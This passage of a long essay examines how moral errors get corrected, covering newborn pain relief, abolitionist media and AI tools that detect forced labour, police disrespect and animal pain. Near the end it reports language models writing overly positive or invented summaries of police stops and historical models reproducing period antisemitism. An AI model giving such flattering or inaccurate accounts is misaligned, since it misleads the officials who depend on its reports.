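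The correction was less complete outside the operating theatre. Cheng, Tabbara and colleagues (2022), in *Intranasal Fentanyl for Procedural Analgesia in Preterm Infants*, wrote that pain management in newborns "continues to be suboptimal" even though good methods exist. In other respects doctors may have overcorrected. *Fentanyl Exposure Is Associated with Adverse Respiratory Outcomes in Ventilated Preterm Neonates* (2026) reports that more than 40 per cent of extremely premature babies now receive fentanyl while on a ventilator. The only large randomised trial of continuous fentanyl for these babies found that it reduced pain from procedures in the first three days but not the lasting pain of ventilation, and that more of the babies given it were still on a ventilator after a week. The old fear of opioids had some basis, but it did not justify operating without them.

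This case fits the ignorance view far better than slavery does. Nobody's fortune depended on withholding fentanyl, the drug was already in the hospital, and doctors believed that their job was to help babies. Evidence from a few dozen patients was enough to start changing practice, whereas the experience of millions of slaves had not been enough to start a similar change. The babies could not organise a movement, so this change did not require the contention by the oppressed that Anderson describes, although nurses and journalists did some of the contending on their behalf.

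Ignorance was only part of the cause. Babies had always cried when someone hurt them, and doctors had explained the crying away. Theories about reflexes and memory made it easier to continue a practice that was convenient and seemed safe. The evidence changed the practice because doctors had little to lose by accepting it.

### What an error detector could change

If most present moral errors resemble the treatment of newborns, AI could help correct them much sooner. It could look for practices that rest on a doubtful factual claim, check whether anyone has tested the claim, and suggest a trial if nobody has. A system that read the medical literature of 1975 might have noticed that doctors had very little evidence that newborns felt no pain. The best places to look would be professions where the people who decide have little stake in the answer.

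If most errors resemble slavery, a detector would help only when it shifted power or made denial harder to sustain. The complaints of slaves in the 1820s show one way information can do this. Officials had to file and answer these records of particular abuses, so they were harder to ignore than a general argument against slavery. AI might help victims produce many more such records, and might check claims such as that slaves were happy against the number who ran away. But it would then be a tool in a political struggle, and the other side could also use AI.

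The detector's owners would also have interests, and they would decide what it looks for and who sees the results. Anderson complained in 2014 that Google tailored search results to each user, and suggested that searches for political information should include random results from far outside the user's usual sources. That would mean giving people results they had not asked for, which is rarely good business. If a company in Liverpool had owned an AI system in 1780, many of its customers would have been slave merchants. An AI company today would face a similar conflict of interest if evidence began to suggest that its own models could suffer.

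The best reply in favour of AI is that most people in such disputes are bystanders, so evidence can defeat those who profit from a practice without persuading any of them. Imagine a parliament of 100 members, of whom 30 profit from a practice, 20 oppose it, and 50 have no stake and have not thought about it. If new evidence persuades 35 of the 50, the reformers have 55 votes and win. But if the 30 can use favours or threats to win over ten of the newly persuaded, the reformers are down to 45 and lose.

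Anderson's account of the American civil rights movement supports this reply. She told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that southern defenders of segregation were happy to talk forever, because they lost nothing by talking. Disruption changed things, together with televised scenes of violence, which existed only because protesters were willing to face it. The scenes embarrassed people in the north, and northern businesses that owned department stores in the south began to press those stores to desegregate. Black southerners already knew what the footage showed, but it mattered because it reached people who had some power over the segregationists and less reason to defend them.

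When nearly everyone benefits a little from a practice, as nearly everyone in the British Empire once did from slave-grown sugar, there are few uninvolved people whom evidence might persuade. Brown thinks this is true of meat, which people go on eating although they already know about the cruelty. If he is right, another report on pigs' suffering would change very little, and AI might do more for pigs by helping to make a substitute cheaper than pork.

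## Information technologies and past moral reform

Reformers have used new means of communication, from cheap prints to television, to put evidence before people with some power and little to lose from reform. If these tools shortened the correction lag, that gives some reason to hope that AI will too. But people who wanted to keep a bad practice or start a worse one could use the same tools.

### The *Brookes* print and the petitions of 1792

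In 1787 Thomas Clarkson and a group of Quakers began a campaign for a parliamentary investigation of the slave trade. According to the American Social History Project's *Stowage of the British slave ship Brookes*, Clarkson toured the slave ports, interviewed crews and collected equipment. He also used ships' crew lists to count the British sailors who died in the trade, because its defenders called it a training ground for the navy. He travelled more than 35,000 miles in the late 1780s and early 1790s, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*.

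Few people in Britain had seen a slave ship or a plantation. Wyman-McCarthy considers this distance the biggest barrier to action, because slavery happened "beyond the line", where Europeans tolerated violence they did not have to watch. The best-known attempt to overcome the distance was a drawing of the *Brookes*, a Liverpool slave ship, which an abolition committee in Plymouth produced at the end of 1788. It shows the lower deck from above, packed with rows of small dark figures. According to Understanding Slavery's *Description of a slave ship, c.1788*, each person had a space 16 inches wide and could neither stand nor sit up fully. The drawing understated the crowding, because it showed 482 people and the ship had carried more than 600.

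The image of the slave ship *Brooks* spread quickly. Princeton University's *219 years ago • Description of a Slave Ship* (2008) dates the first London version to late April 1789 and two Philadelphia versions to that June and July. In July the London committee recorded orders for 8,700 copies, 7,000 of them woodcuts. SIUE's *Slave Ship Brooks* quotes Clarkson as writing that the image made "an instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it".

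In 1791 the House of Commons rejected abolishing the slave trade by 163 votes to 88, although it had heard a great deal of evidence. Abolitionists then published an abstract of the evidence for the public. The National Library of Scotland notes that one witness was Hercules Ross, who owned an estate in Jamaica but wanted the trade to end, so planters could not easily say that he knew nothing about it. William Dickson, a campaigner from Moffat, toured Scotland for three months for the London committee. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions against the trade, 185 of them from Scotland. New Internationalist's *Anti-slavery pioneers* (2007) reports more than 350,000 signatures.

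That April the Commons voted for gradual abolition. Members probably knew little more about slave ships than they had a year earlier, but they had a much better idea of how many people objected to the slave trade. Gradual abolition was also easier to support than the bill of 1791, so the petitions can't explain the whole change. Still, the printed evidence seems to have given people a reason to sign petitions, which in turn gave politicians a reason to act. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, draw a similar lesson for opponents of animal farming, recommending that they launch petitions together with books, articles and images that supporters can wear, as abolitionists wore medallions with the words "Am I Not a Man And a Brother?"

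Petitions had less effect on the House of Lords, whose members did not face election. Planters and merchants sent petitions too, according to UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament*. Mass support could also harm a cause. In 1793, when the government was already nervous about workers organising politically, Sheffield sent a petition with 8,000 names. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* suggests that such support could frighten the government, and the French Revolution made popular movements look even more dangerous. Clarkson's evidence helped to win over the Commons in about five years, but the slave trade stayed legal for another fifteen.

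### The post, the camera and television

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society tried to reach slaveholders directly by mailing large numbers of antislavery papers to ministers, politicians and other prominent people in the South. A crowd in Charleston, South Carolina, broke into the post office, took the papers and burned them. The postmaster general, Amos Kendall, then allowed southern postmasters to hold back such mail. Congress refused President Andrew Jackson's request to ban it outright, but southern postmasters went on withholding it.

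The campaign failed in the South, where its readers had the most to lose from abolition and their allies ran the post offices. It did better in the North, where many people who cared little about slaves valued free speech. Abolitionists could now tell them that slavery threatened it, and the House of Representatives strengthened that argument by refusing to consider antislavery petitions from 1836 to 1844. But slavery lasted thirty years after the Charleston fire, so any help the campaign gave was slow and indirect.

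Photographs seem to have worked faster in the Congo, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his private colony. His agents forced people there to gather rubber. In 1890 George Washington Williams, a black American historian who had travelled to the Congo, published an open letter accusing Leopold's government of cruelty and slavery. The letter drew attention but changed little. About ten years later E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. Almost nothing was going out to pay for the rubber, so he concluded that people were not gathering it freely.

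In 1904 Alice Seeley Harris, a British missionary, photographed a father looking at the severed hand and foot of his small daughter. Missionaries and Morel's Congo Reform Association projected pictures like this one at public meetings in Britain and the United States. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, eighteen years after the open letter and four years after the photograph. This comparison overstates the effect of photography, because the British consul Roger Casement also published an official report on the abuses in 1904, and Morel was an exceptional organiser. Some forms of forced labour continued under Belgian rule.

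Televised violence against civil rights marchers had its quickest effect in 1965. On 7 March, state troopers in Selma, Alabama, beat voting rights marchers, and the networks showed the film that evening. President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress for a voting rights law eight days later and signed it in August. But since 1870 the Constitution had forbidden states to deny the vote because of race, so television may have cut only a few months from a 95-year delay. Television had also helped activists to organise the movement, and García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim (2022), in *Information Networks and Collective Action*, call it and radio key instruments for doing so.

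### How fast protest travels

García-Jimeno and colleagues also measured how much faster a protest spreads when news of it can travel. They studied the Women's Temperance Crusade, in which almost 150,000 American women marched, prayed and sang to get saloons to close. The Crusade began in Fredonia, New York, in December 1873 and reached 29 states within months, when women could vote only in Wyoming and Utah. Trains carried its speakers and the newspapers that reported its marches.

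The economists used 471 railway accidents to test the effect of rail links, because towns with a railway also differed from other towns in other ways. Derailments cut off nearby towns for reasons unrelated to alcohol, so any drop in protest there probably came from the loss of news and visitors. The records do not give the length of each disruption, so the economists assumed that the lines around an accident stayed closed for seven days. When the crusade was spreading fastest, one more protest among the towns linked to a town by rail made that town about six times as likely to hold its own event in the next ten days.

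The telegraph mattered to the spread of the Women's Temperance Crusade mainly in towns that also had a railway. About 2 per cent of towns with neither joined the crusade, as did about the same share of the few with only a telegraph. The share was 6.4 per cent for towns with only a railway and 8 per cent for towns with both. In the two weeks after a neighbouring town protested, a town with both was 10 percentage points more likely to protest than a town with only one. García-Jimeno told the American Economic Association, in *The spread of the Women's Temperance Crusade* (2022), that it is therefore "probably not enough to just think about the internet" when explaining protest today.

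News of protest does not always spread through newer channels. Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, studied the Swing riots, a wave of unrest in the English countryside in 1830 and 1831. They found that news of the riots spread through personal and trade contacts, and they found no evidence that transport links or the mass media carried it. They also found that local organisers played an important part.

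The temperance study also counts protests, which are an early step towards correction. García-Jimeno and colleagues had no data on how many saloons closed in each town, but they report that the crusade did not keep saloons closed for long. It may also have provoked male voters in Ohio, where the party opposed to temperance made large gains in 1874. The crusade's main result was a permanent organisation, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which later campaigned for both women's suffrage and the prohibition of alcohol. Trains and telegraphs had helped spread the movement behind both reforms, but Americans kept women's suffrage and repealed prohibition in 1933, after thirteen years.

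### Cable television in Indian villages

Television may also change a norm when nobody is campaigning. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster used a survey of households in 180 Indian villages, repeated in three successive years. Cable television reached 21 of the villages for the first time during the survey, and they compared changes there with changes elsewhere. In 2009 they reported that after cable arrived, women became less likely to accept wife-beating or to prefer sons, had more say in household decisions and had fewer children. Most of this happened within a year. The programmes were ordinary entertainment, often about city families in which women had more freedom.

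*All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) reproduced most of the analysis from the original data and code but found serious weaknesses. The result on wife-beating depended heavily on one survey question. Jensen and Oster had described it as asking whether a husband may beat his wife if her family fails to provide expected gifts, such as jewellery, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who misuses household money. In Tamil Nadu, about 80 per cent of women said yes, compared with 3 per cent who had accepted beatings over gifts in a national survey. Without this question, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant.

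When Iversen and Palmer-Jones counted only women who rejected beating in every situation, cable television had no effect. It also had no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54 per cent of the sample. The finding on household decisions held up better, at least by Jensen and Oster's own measure. Cable may therefore have changed some attitudes among women with some education, but Jensen and Oster's study is weak support for the idea that a new medium can quickly free the people a norm hurts most.

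### Media that spread harm

The same methods have linked popular media to violence. In 1915 the director D. W. Griffith released *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that portrayed black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. About 10 million people saw it in two years. Because few theatres could show it, distributors took it from town to town for nearly five years. Ang used this slow tour, in a study also called *The Birth of a Nation*, to compare places before and after the film arrived.

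Ang found that a county was four times as likely to have a lynching in the month after the film arrived. A popular comedy of 1918 had no such effect. To study the longer run, Ang compared counties that had a theatre in 1914, and so could show the film, with counties that had none. Showing the film raised a county's chance of later having a Klan chapter by more than 60 percentage points. The new Klan copied its white robes and burning crosses, neither of which the original Klan had used, from the film.

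*A Critique of “The Birth of a Nation”* calls this analysis "ill-conceived and poorly executed" and argues that historians had already explained the Klan's revival. It dates the Klan's rapid growth to 1919–1924, when the film was at least four years old, so other causes must have mattered too. The Klan's robes and crosses are still hard to explain without the film. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, then a young civil rights organisation, saw the danger and tried to have the film banned in many places, but had lasting success only in Kansas. Griffith reportedly offered $10,000 to anyone who could find a factual error in the film.

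During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died, the radio station RTLM urged the Hutu majority to kill the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates the effect of the broadcasts by comparing villages where hills blocked the signal with similar villages nearby that received it. Where coverage was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between villages, the courts later prosecuted 12 to 13 per cent more people for taking part. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, a tenth of the total, to the station. Many of them lived outside its range and probably joined through militias in neighbouring villages. The effect seemed strongest where fewer people could read.

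Later work supports only part of this. In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024) used what they consider better measures of coverage and participation. They found that killing was more likely to begin at once where RTLM could be heard, but they found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), which drew on interviews with perpetrators, had already concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide and that its effects depended on the surrounding situation. Even on these more cautious accounts, the radio seems to have helped the killers start sooner.

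Radio was also used to promote reconciliation. In a year-long experiment in Rwanda after the genocide, *Reducing intergroup prejudice and conflict using the media* (2009) compared people who listened to a soap opera about prejudice and reconciliation with people who listened to one about health. The first group changed both their behaviour and their view of what was socially normal on matters such as intermarriage, trust and open dissent. On Bicchieri's account of norms, a broadcast that changes what people think others expect can be powerful, and can make either reconciliation or killing look normal.

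### Why the famous cases can mislead

While abolitionists were printing pictures, Britain was also becoming richer, more people could read, and after 1832 more men could vote. Literate people bought pamphlets and signed petitions, and voters could put pressure on Parliament. Each of these changes could have helped both the media and the reform, so the two might have grown together even if neither had much effect on the other. Sauer lists several possible drivers of moral progress besides new knowledge, including technology, social movements and the growing size of societies. In Britain, the American Revolution had also made slavery a political issue before anyone drew the *Brookes*. Denmark banned its slave trade without a comparable popular campaign.

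Successful campaigns are also easier to remember. The House of Commons received about a million public petitions between 1780 and 1918, and most people could name very few of them. If 100 campaigns used a printing press, 100 did not, and ten in each group succeeded, the press would have made no difference to the success rate. Yet anyone who studied only the ten successful printed campaigns would find that every success used a press. Anthis and Anthis chose British antislavery partly because it succeeded and left good records, so it is a useful source of tactics but a poor guide to how often they work.

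The studies of trains, theatres and hills avoid some of these problems, since an accident or a hill does not make anyone richer or more literate. But most of their evidence concerns how people in particular places behaved over weeks, months or a few years. None can show whether a society with telegraphs corrects more of its moral errors in a century than a society without them. The studies also need places the medium had not reached to compare with, which Ang notes is a problem for research on modern media because hardly anyone is left unexposed. AI will create the same difficulty if it reaches nearly everyone within a few years.

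### What to expect of AI

Judging by these cases, a new information technology will probably spread protest and imitation faster, which will help bad causes as well as good ones. It should shorten the correction lag most where people outside the practice have power over it, as northern politicians did over Alabama. Where the people who profit from a practice also control the channel, as in Charleston in 1835, it may have little effect for a long time. None of the cases suggests that a faster medium will by itself favour sound criticism over false alarms.

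AI might differ from these earlier technologies because it can produce and judge evidence as well as carry it. The Plymouth drawing reached London and Philadelphia within months, but Clarkson needed years of travel to gather his material. AI could do some of that kind of work much faster. Print and radio carry lies and facts equally well, but an AI system could have listed the errors in Griffith's film for anyone who asked, whether or not someone claimed the $10,000. If AI systems judge such claims well and people consult them, sound criticism could gain an advantage it lacked in print, film and radio.

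The same abilities could weaken evidence. García-Jimeno and colleagues warn that social media may stop being useful for organising protest if fake news becomes common. The *Brookes* print was persuasive partly because the ship existed and anyone who doubted the dimensions could have it measured. Harris's photographs were hard to dismiss because faking one took skill. Once anybody can make a convincing picture of an atrocity in seconds, a guilty government can call the real pictures fakes, and reformers will have to prove where each one came from.

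AI could also make censorship harder to notice. The mob in Charleston burned the mail publicly, and abolitionists won support in the North by complaining about it. If a company or government trained an AI system to leave out the best argument against a practice, its users might never learn that the argument existed, and reformers would have no public act of censorship to protest.

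## Using AI to gather evidence of harm

Thomas Clarkson gathered evidence against the slave trade by touring ports, interviewing crews and reading crew lists. Researchers can now do similar work from a distance by running software on satellite pictures, ships' radio signals, police video and photographs of animals' faces. They could use it to find more breaches of a norm that people already accept, such as the ban on forced labour, or to find harm in a practice that people think is harmless. Many doctors once thought it was harmless, for example, to operate on newborn babies without painkillers.

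Only the second task can detect a new moral error. The first task still matters, because a society hasn't corrected an error until the practice actually ends. Brazil abolished slavery in 1888, but Sinimbú (2026) reports in *Urban activity accounted for most slave labor in Brazil last year* that Brazilian authorities rescued 2,772 people from conditions resembling slavery in 2025.

### Forced labour on fishing ships

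Many large fishing ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position, and satellites pick up the signal. McDonald, Costello and colleagues (2021), in *Satellites can reveal global extent of forced labor*, used these signals to look for ships whose crews were working against their will. They searched public reports for ships with at least one of the International Labour Organization's eleven signs of forced labour, which include violence, withheld wages and confiscated identity papers. They found 193 such ships, but only about 20 had usable transponder data from the right year.

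They then used journalists' reports and interviews with campaigners to identify 27 traces that would show up in the data, such as a ship's engine power, how far it goes from port and how many hours a day it fishes. A program compared the reported ships with about 16,000 others and learned to score any ship by its resemblance to the reported ones. It rated 92 to 100 per cent of the reported cases as high-risk, along with 14 to 26 per cent of all the ships. Between 57,000 and 100,000 people worked on those high-risk ships.

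Nobody could say how many of the flags were false alarms, because the researchers had no list of ships that were free of forced labour. A ship that nobody had reported might treat its crew well or might not have been caught. *AIS-based profiling of fishing vessels falls short as a 'proof of concept'* (2021) criticised the study's small dataset, assumptions and testing. McDonald and colleagues, in *Reply to Swartz et al*, conceded that their scores did not give the probability that a ship used forced labour.

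Joo, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a responsible machine learning approach to identify forced labor in fisheries*, built a better model. They used 72 reported cases and a confidential list of 53 ships that government inspectors had certified as meeting the ILO's standards. The new model correctly classified 89 per cent of the reported cases and 98 per cent of the certified ships.

The false-alarm figure offers limited reassurance because all 53 certified ships were trawlers. The model was also worse at detecting forced labour on trawlers than on other ships, so it may be less likely to flag trawlers of any kind. Most of its flags were for ships that catch squid or fish with very long lines, and there were no certified ships of those kinds to test it on.

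This uncertainty greatly affects how likely a flagged ship is to be using forced labour. Joo and colleagues estimated that at most about 28 per cent of ships could be using forced labour, and they set the model to flag roughly that share, or 280 out of 1,000 ships. If the model catches 89 per cent of the ships using forced labour and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, about 266 of the 280 flags are correct, but only about 103 are correct if it wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. Joo and colleagues argue that overestimating does little harm if officials use the flags to choose which ships to inspect and never as evidence in court.

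But officials rarely inspect fishing ships for forced labour. In Global Fishing Watch's *In Conversation with Rocío Joo*, Joo says that the latest model is right about more than 90 per cent of both ships reported for forced labour and certified ships, but that the "near-total absence" of labour inspections in fishing is one of the greatest obstacles. Of 23 ships reported for forced labour that McDonald and colleagues could follow, 13 were still operating in 2018, though some may have had new owners. The Maritime Executive's *Forced Labor Persists Aboard Fishing Vessels in South-East Asia* (2026) reports that a large ILO survey found migrant workers on the region's ships still suffer abuse.

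Governments act faster on the same kind of data when the offence is illegal fishing. According to allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026), a patrol boat off Gabon stopped three unlicensed trawlers in a marine reserve in July 2026 because analysts at the non-profit Global Fishing Watch had worked out where to look. Putranto (2026), in *Asia excels at tracking fishing vessels but fails those on board*, criticises this gap between tracking ships and protecting their crews. The difference probably has more to do with governments' interests than with technology, since governments lose something when fish are stolen, while the crew are often foreigners who can't vote there.

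### Charcoal camps and brick kilns

In and around the Brazilian Amazon, illegal camps burn trees to make charcoal for the steel industry. Some workers do 16-hour days without pay. Prosecutors used to rely on tips, many anonymous, and the camps had often moved by the time anyone found them. But the kilns are visible from space because they stand in neat rows and give off thick smoke. In 2022, Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, explained how a team there trained image-recognition software on already documented sites, then ran it on near-daily satellite images.

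Stanford's *Satellite data reveals hidden labor trafficking in Brazil* (2026) reports that the software found nearly 200 sites the authorities had not known about, and that prosecutors inspected 130 of them. They carried out ten times as many raids as before and rescued more than ten times as many workers as in a typical year. The number of workers rescued per raid therefore did not fall, although it could be expected to when inspectors move beyond the most obvious sites.

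This is the best evidence that AI has helped to free people, but Stanford does not give an error rate or report how many of the 130 sites used forced labour. A comparison with typical years also can't separate the effect of the software from that of extra staff or political support. *Using AI to Detect Human Trafficking from Space in the Brazilian Amazon*, from the Stanford Human Trafficking Data Lab, describes a study designed to measure the software's effect on inspections and rescues more carefully.

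Brick kilns in South Asia are a similar target, because many of their workers are working off debts they can't escape. *Detecting Brick Kiln Infrastructure at Scale* (2026) compares several kinds of model on satellite images in which each pixel covers about 15 centimetres of ground. The models find kilns, but someone still has to go and ask whether the workers are free to leave.

The Indian organisation Volunteers for Social Justice has used kiln maps since 2019 to free bonded labourers and recover unpaid wages, according to the Royal Geographical Society's *Using Earth observation to tackle modern slavery*. The United Nations Development Programme put the maps into an app for inspectors. The trade association techUK (2026) says the system behind the maps uses the inspectors' findings to improve its later choices. The ship models need this kind of feedback too, but can't get it until somebody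 starts inspecting ships.

### Respect in police traffic stops

American police departments record far more video than anyone can watch. In 2017 Rob Voigt and colleagues analyzed such recordings and found that officers systematically showed black drivers less respect during routine stops. By 2024 some of the same researchers were using footage to test whether training changed how officers spoke. The 2017 study measured a disparity that many black drivers already knew about, and it concerned a norm of equal treatment that police departments already accepted in principle.

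How respectful a traffic stop seems can depend on who is judging it. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) used a random sample of about 1,000 stops by the Los Angeles police. For some of these stops, 27 people rated the respect shown by the officer and the driver on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave their reasons. Five raters had police experience, two had been arrested or imprisoned, and 20 had neither background. These backgrounds significantly predicted the ratings, but the raters' age, gender and race did not.

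The researchers then trained a language model to predict each person's rating of an officer from the transcript. Its average error was 0.35 points for the raters with a history of arrest or prison and about 0.7 for those with police experience. The first group had only two people, so the model may have learned their individual habits and little about people who have been in prison. The transcripts also leave out tone of voice and facial expression, so they don't show whether an officer said "sir" with contempt.

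If the researchers had averaged all the ratings into one score, the two people who had been arrested would have barely affected it. A department could then have used a score that looked precise but mostly reflected how everyone else saw the stop. Golazizian and colleagues avoid this by predicting each group's view separately, but someone still has to decide which group's view should lead to a complaint or more training.

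Access to the evidence is another problem. Researchers in Los Angeles work under contracts with the police that restrict what they can share, and *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), which analyses footage from Rochester, New York, had a contributor from the city's police department. A department with something to hide could decline to take part.

### Pain in animals

Animals can't report pain, and prey animals in particular may show few signs of it. Veterinary researchers score photographs of an animal's face on a "grimace scale", using features such as narrowed eyes and the position of the ears. *Faces of time*, a history of this work, describes a 2018 program that detected pain in mice with 94 per cent accuracy after being trained on more than 5,700 pictures of them. Among later programs for other animals, one for rats found 97 per cent of the facial movements it was looking for, but those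 that judged whether cats or goats were in pain were much less accurate than the one for mice. The table gives figures from that history and from two reviews, *Artificial Intelligence in Veterinary Neurology* and *Clinical interpretation of body language and behavioral modifications to recognize pain*.

| Animal | What the software analysed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | Photographs of faces | 94% |
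| Cows | Restlessness and chewing the cud | 82% |
| Cats | Measured points on the face | about 77% |
| Cats | Whole photographs of faces | about 65% |
| Goats | Video of faces | 60% |

The errors matter more on a farm than in a laboratory. Suppose five cows in a hundred are in pain, and the software correctly classifies 82 per cent of the cows in pain and 82 per cent of the others. It would find about four of the five and wrongly flag about 17 others. For goats, 60 per cent accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin if half the animals are in pain. Results from one species are also hard to apply to another. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Decoding of Animal Micro-Expressions* notes that facial expressions differ across mammals in both form and function.

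Software can detect pain that people miss only if its training doesn't depend entirely on what people notice. In *PainSeeker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on pictures of six rats before and after dental treatment. Eight experts had scored the pictures on the grimace scale, so the model learned to reproduce their scores. In the cow study, by contrast, researchers put capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, on some of the animals, so they knew which ones had a reason to be in pain. The review that describes this study also reports that software has outperformed human experts at recognising pain in sheep.

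These tools have not yet had an effect comparable to the raids in Brazil. The same review says they are still being developed for several species and recommends them as an aid to vets and animal keepers, whose training remains important.

### Finding harm where people see none

None of the three kinds of work has yet clearly exposed harm in a practice that people thought harmless. Forced labour was already illegal, and police departments already said that officers should treat drivers equally. The animal studies come closest, but they mostly use conditions that people already expected to hurt, such as castration and lameness.

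Researchers could pick a routine procedure that farmers consider painless, give half the animals a painkiller, and film them all before and after. They could then use AI to check the footage for signs of pain. If the AI found signs of pain only in the untreated half, farmers would have a reason to reconsider. The fentanyl trial of 1987 changed the treatment of newborn babies in roughly this way, though it measured stress hormones.

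Court records could serve the same purpose. A model could learn to predict which defendants a judge will jail before trial, and researchers could then examine what the predictions depend on. They might find that judges more often released defendants whose relatives came to court than others facing the same charge, a pattern nobody had set out to look for. People would still have to decide whether the pattern was unfair, because a judge might reply that relatives help a defendant turn up for trial.

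### What the models miss

The ship model shows how a definition of harm can narrow when it is turned into training data. The ILO's list includes debt bondage, but McDonald and colleagues found only one case of it among the reported ships. Most of the reports described abusive conditions, isolation and crews who could not leave. The model learned from how those ships behaved, so it may overlook a ship that keeps its crew through debt but calls at port like any other. Its training cases also came only from fisheries that journalists had chosen to investigate. Models trained on a society's texts can similarly miss harms that the society overlooks.

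Some harms leave almost no trace in any record. Souza (2026) reports in *Com megaoperação, Brasil acumula 70 mil resgatados da escravidão* on an operation that rescued 479 people across Brazil. Two were black women aged 90 and 65 who had been domestic workers for the same family for 75 and 58 years, so they started at about 15 and seven. There was no smoke or kilns to photograph. According to Sinimbú, 68 per cent of the people rescued in 2025 worked in urban areas, where a search for charcoal camps would not have found them.

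Data on harms to dignity or to a way of life are even scarcer. If a dam floods a fishing village and the villagers find better-paid work in a town, records will show that their incomes rose, but not that they lost neighbours, festivals and a skill they were proud of. An AI system could interview thousands of such people about these losses, but only if someone thought to ask.

Language models can introduce errors because they state false things as fluently as true ones. The Rochester project uses them to summarize encounters between police and civilians, and an invented insult in a summary could damage an officer's career. In Los Angeles, the errors tended to be too positive. Golazizian and colleagues found that models too often credited people with warmth, and had to train them to stop giving vague, overly positive explanations. A police chief who read only the model's output from before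 this training might have concluded that there was little to fix. Since nobody can watch all the footage, the practical safeguard is for people to check a random sample, including stops in which the model found nothing wrong.

Better evidence often requires closer surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) points out that satellite tools can suggest where to look for child labour but can't observe individual children. It proposes cameras that detect children and estimate their ages in real time. In one earlier test, the best of three methods for identifying minors found only 75.3 per cent of those in a set of pictures. Such a camera also has to film every adult at the workplace, and an employer could use the same footage to see who was resting or talking to a union organiser.

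The case of the two women in Brazil presents the hardest choice. An AI system watching or listening inside the house could have found them sooner, but it would also have had to monitor many households that had done nothing wrong.

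## Whether a model can see past the norms of its own time

Engineers can build software that searches for forced labour because people already agree that forced labour is wrong. It is less clear whether an AI system could condemn a practice that almost everyone around it accepted. Researchers could test this by training a language model only on texts written before 1750 and seeing whether it condemned slavery.

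### How training favours the majority

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. If 95 of every 100 passages about slavery treat it as normal, a model that usually does the same will predict well. But the model also learns from the other five, and it can write in their style when a prompt resembles them. For example, it might condemn slavery if the prompt opens like a Quaker sermon.

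Companies usually train the model further by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind the raters prefer. This gives the model something more like a settled opinion and can almost remove the minority view. If 90 of 100 raters in 1750 London preferred an answer that defended slavery, the training could push the model to defend it nearly every time. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *ProgressGym* that such ratings contain the raters' moral blind spots, which a widely used model could reinforce in its users.

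A model trained on the texts of 1750 could still have learned from some dissent about slavery. Gregory of Nyssa's sermon against it had survived, and Benjamin Lay had published a book against slaveholding. The Germantown petition was an unpublished manuscript, so a model trained on printed texts would have missed it.

Later disputes left more dissent on record. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) analyses 6,531 parliamentary speeches on women's suffrage, by supporters and opponents. A model trained on these debates would have learned the arguments on each side. But women could not stand for Parliament until 1918, so men made all the earlier speeches, including those in favour of women's votes.

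### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have started to build historical language models, which learn only from texts written before a chosen date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of these models, and the earliest cutoff among them is 1875, after Britain and the United States had abolished slavery. Researchers can't use these models to answer the question about 1750, but they can use them to see how closely a model follows the norms of a later period.

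The table describes five historical models. Many of its figures come from Kocur's *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Last year of training text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 onwards |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens of English |
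| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Kocur's largest Polish model | 1918 | 0.35 billion | 6.7 billion tokens of Polish |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English |

Kocur's Polish models learned from books and periodicals published between 1800 and 1918, and they reproduce the antisemitism of the period. A test could easily miss this. If such a model wrote antisemitic text when prompted about "the Jewish question", a phrase antisemites often used, but not when prompted about the harvest, someone who tried only the harvest prompt might conclude that the model had no such prejudice. Tests of modern models could miss prejudices in the same way.

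Historians want this faithfulness to the period. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth explain in *History LLMs* that a modern model can't exclude its knowledge of later events, even if a user tells it to pretend. They say that their Ranke-4B models reproduce the moral judgements of their period more reliably. If so, the same kind of training would make a model a poor judge of its own period's norms.

Talkie-1930 is the largest of the five. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931, as they describe in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Some later text slipped through, so the model has some information about the Second World War and the United Nations. They then trained it to hold a conversation, starting with old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias. But they also used modern Claude models to judge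 its answers and produce practice conversations, so the chat version has modern influences too.

### Twelve moral questions for a 1930 model

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, twelve moral questions. The models took opposite sides on ten. This suggests that a model's morals come from the period of its training text, though the result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions.

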